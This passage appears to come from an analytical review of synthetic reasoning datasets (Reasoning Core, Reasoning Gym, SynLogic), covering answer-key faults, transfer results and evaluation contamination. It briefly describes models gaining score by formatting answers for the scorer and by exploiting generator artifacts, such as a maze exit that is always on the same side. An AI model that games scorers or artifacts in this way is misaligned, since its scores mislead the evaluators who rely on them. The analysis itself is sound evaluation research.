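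These faults can reward a model for doing the wrong thing. A model that learned to reproduce the stored Futoshiki solutions would have to ignore the inequality signs. In the rectangle task, the answer key records how the program made the picture, so a model that counts correctly can be marked wrong.

The audit doesn't establish that Reasoning Core is the more reliable collection, because Reasoning Core repeatedly corrected its own generators before the final review and audited the others after they had been published.

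### Whether the gains carry over

Training on these collections can help with other tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category of Reasoning Gym and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy rose in all five categories tested, by 2.0 to 11.7 points. Training on algorithmic tasks also raised the score on algebra from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent, but training on algebra or games slightly lowered the score on ARC puzzles. The training rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers, so some of the gains may have come from the model learning to format its answers so that the scorer could parse them.

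Sileo and colleagues compared the collections by replacing a fifth of the training data for a 3-billion-parameter model with each one in turn. The table gives scores averaged over five runs. DROP tests reading comprehension, LogiQA tests logical reasoning, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and BBH-test consists of algorithmic tasks from a wider benchmark.

| Collection added | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH-test |
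|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |

Reasoning Core improved all four scores, but only the gain on DROP was large. Reasoning Gym and SynLogic both lowered the BBH-test score. These comparisons show whether the training helps on other tasks, but not whether a model that learned Sudoku from one generator can solve Sudokus from another.

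One of SynLogic's results comes closer to a test on held-out generators. Liu and colleagues trained two models for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and code and the other on both plus SynLogic. Adding SynLogic raised the score on BBEH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, from 18.5 to 28.6 per cent. SynLogic includes independently written versions of some BBEH tasks, so part of this gain may come from transfer between different generators for the same task. Separate scores for the shared tasks would show how much of the gain came from them.

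SynLogic and Reasoning Gym both include Sudoku, so an evaluator could train one model on each version and test both models on both versions. This would produce a small cross-generator matrix without a new generator, but the evaluator would need to match the puzzles' format and difficulty.

### Why a training generator is no longer an independent test

A model has little chance to learn a generator's artifacts unless it trains on that generator. If it does train on it, it can learn them and still use them when tested on new seeds. In the earlier maze example, a model that had learned that the exit was always on the same side scored 18 points higher than one that traced routes equally well but guessed when it couldn't trace one.

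Liu and colleagues confirmed that no SynLogic problem was identical to one in the benchmark test sets. This check protects against memorised instances, but a model could still learn regularities that SynLogic's generators share with the benchmarks' generators. Even generators written independently may use the same construction method or similar sentence templates.

Sileo and colleagues have released about 10 billion tokens of problems from Reasoning Core, along with large samples from Reasoning Gym and SynLogic. Developers can train any later model on this data. Unless they disclose what they used, a model's score on these collections may only reflect its performance on held-out seeds from generators it was trained on. To keep an independent test, a designer can set aside a separately written generator for each task before training begins and use it only for final evaluation.
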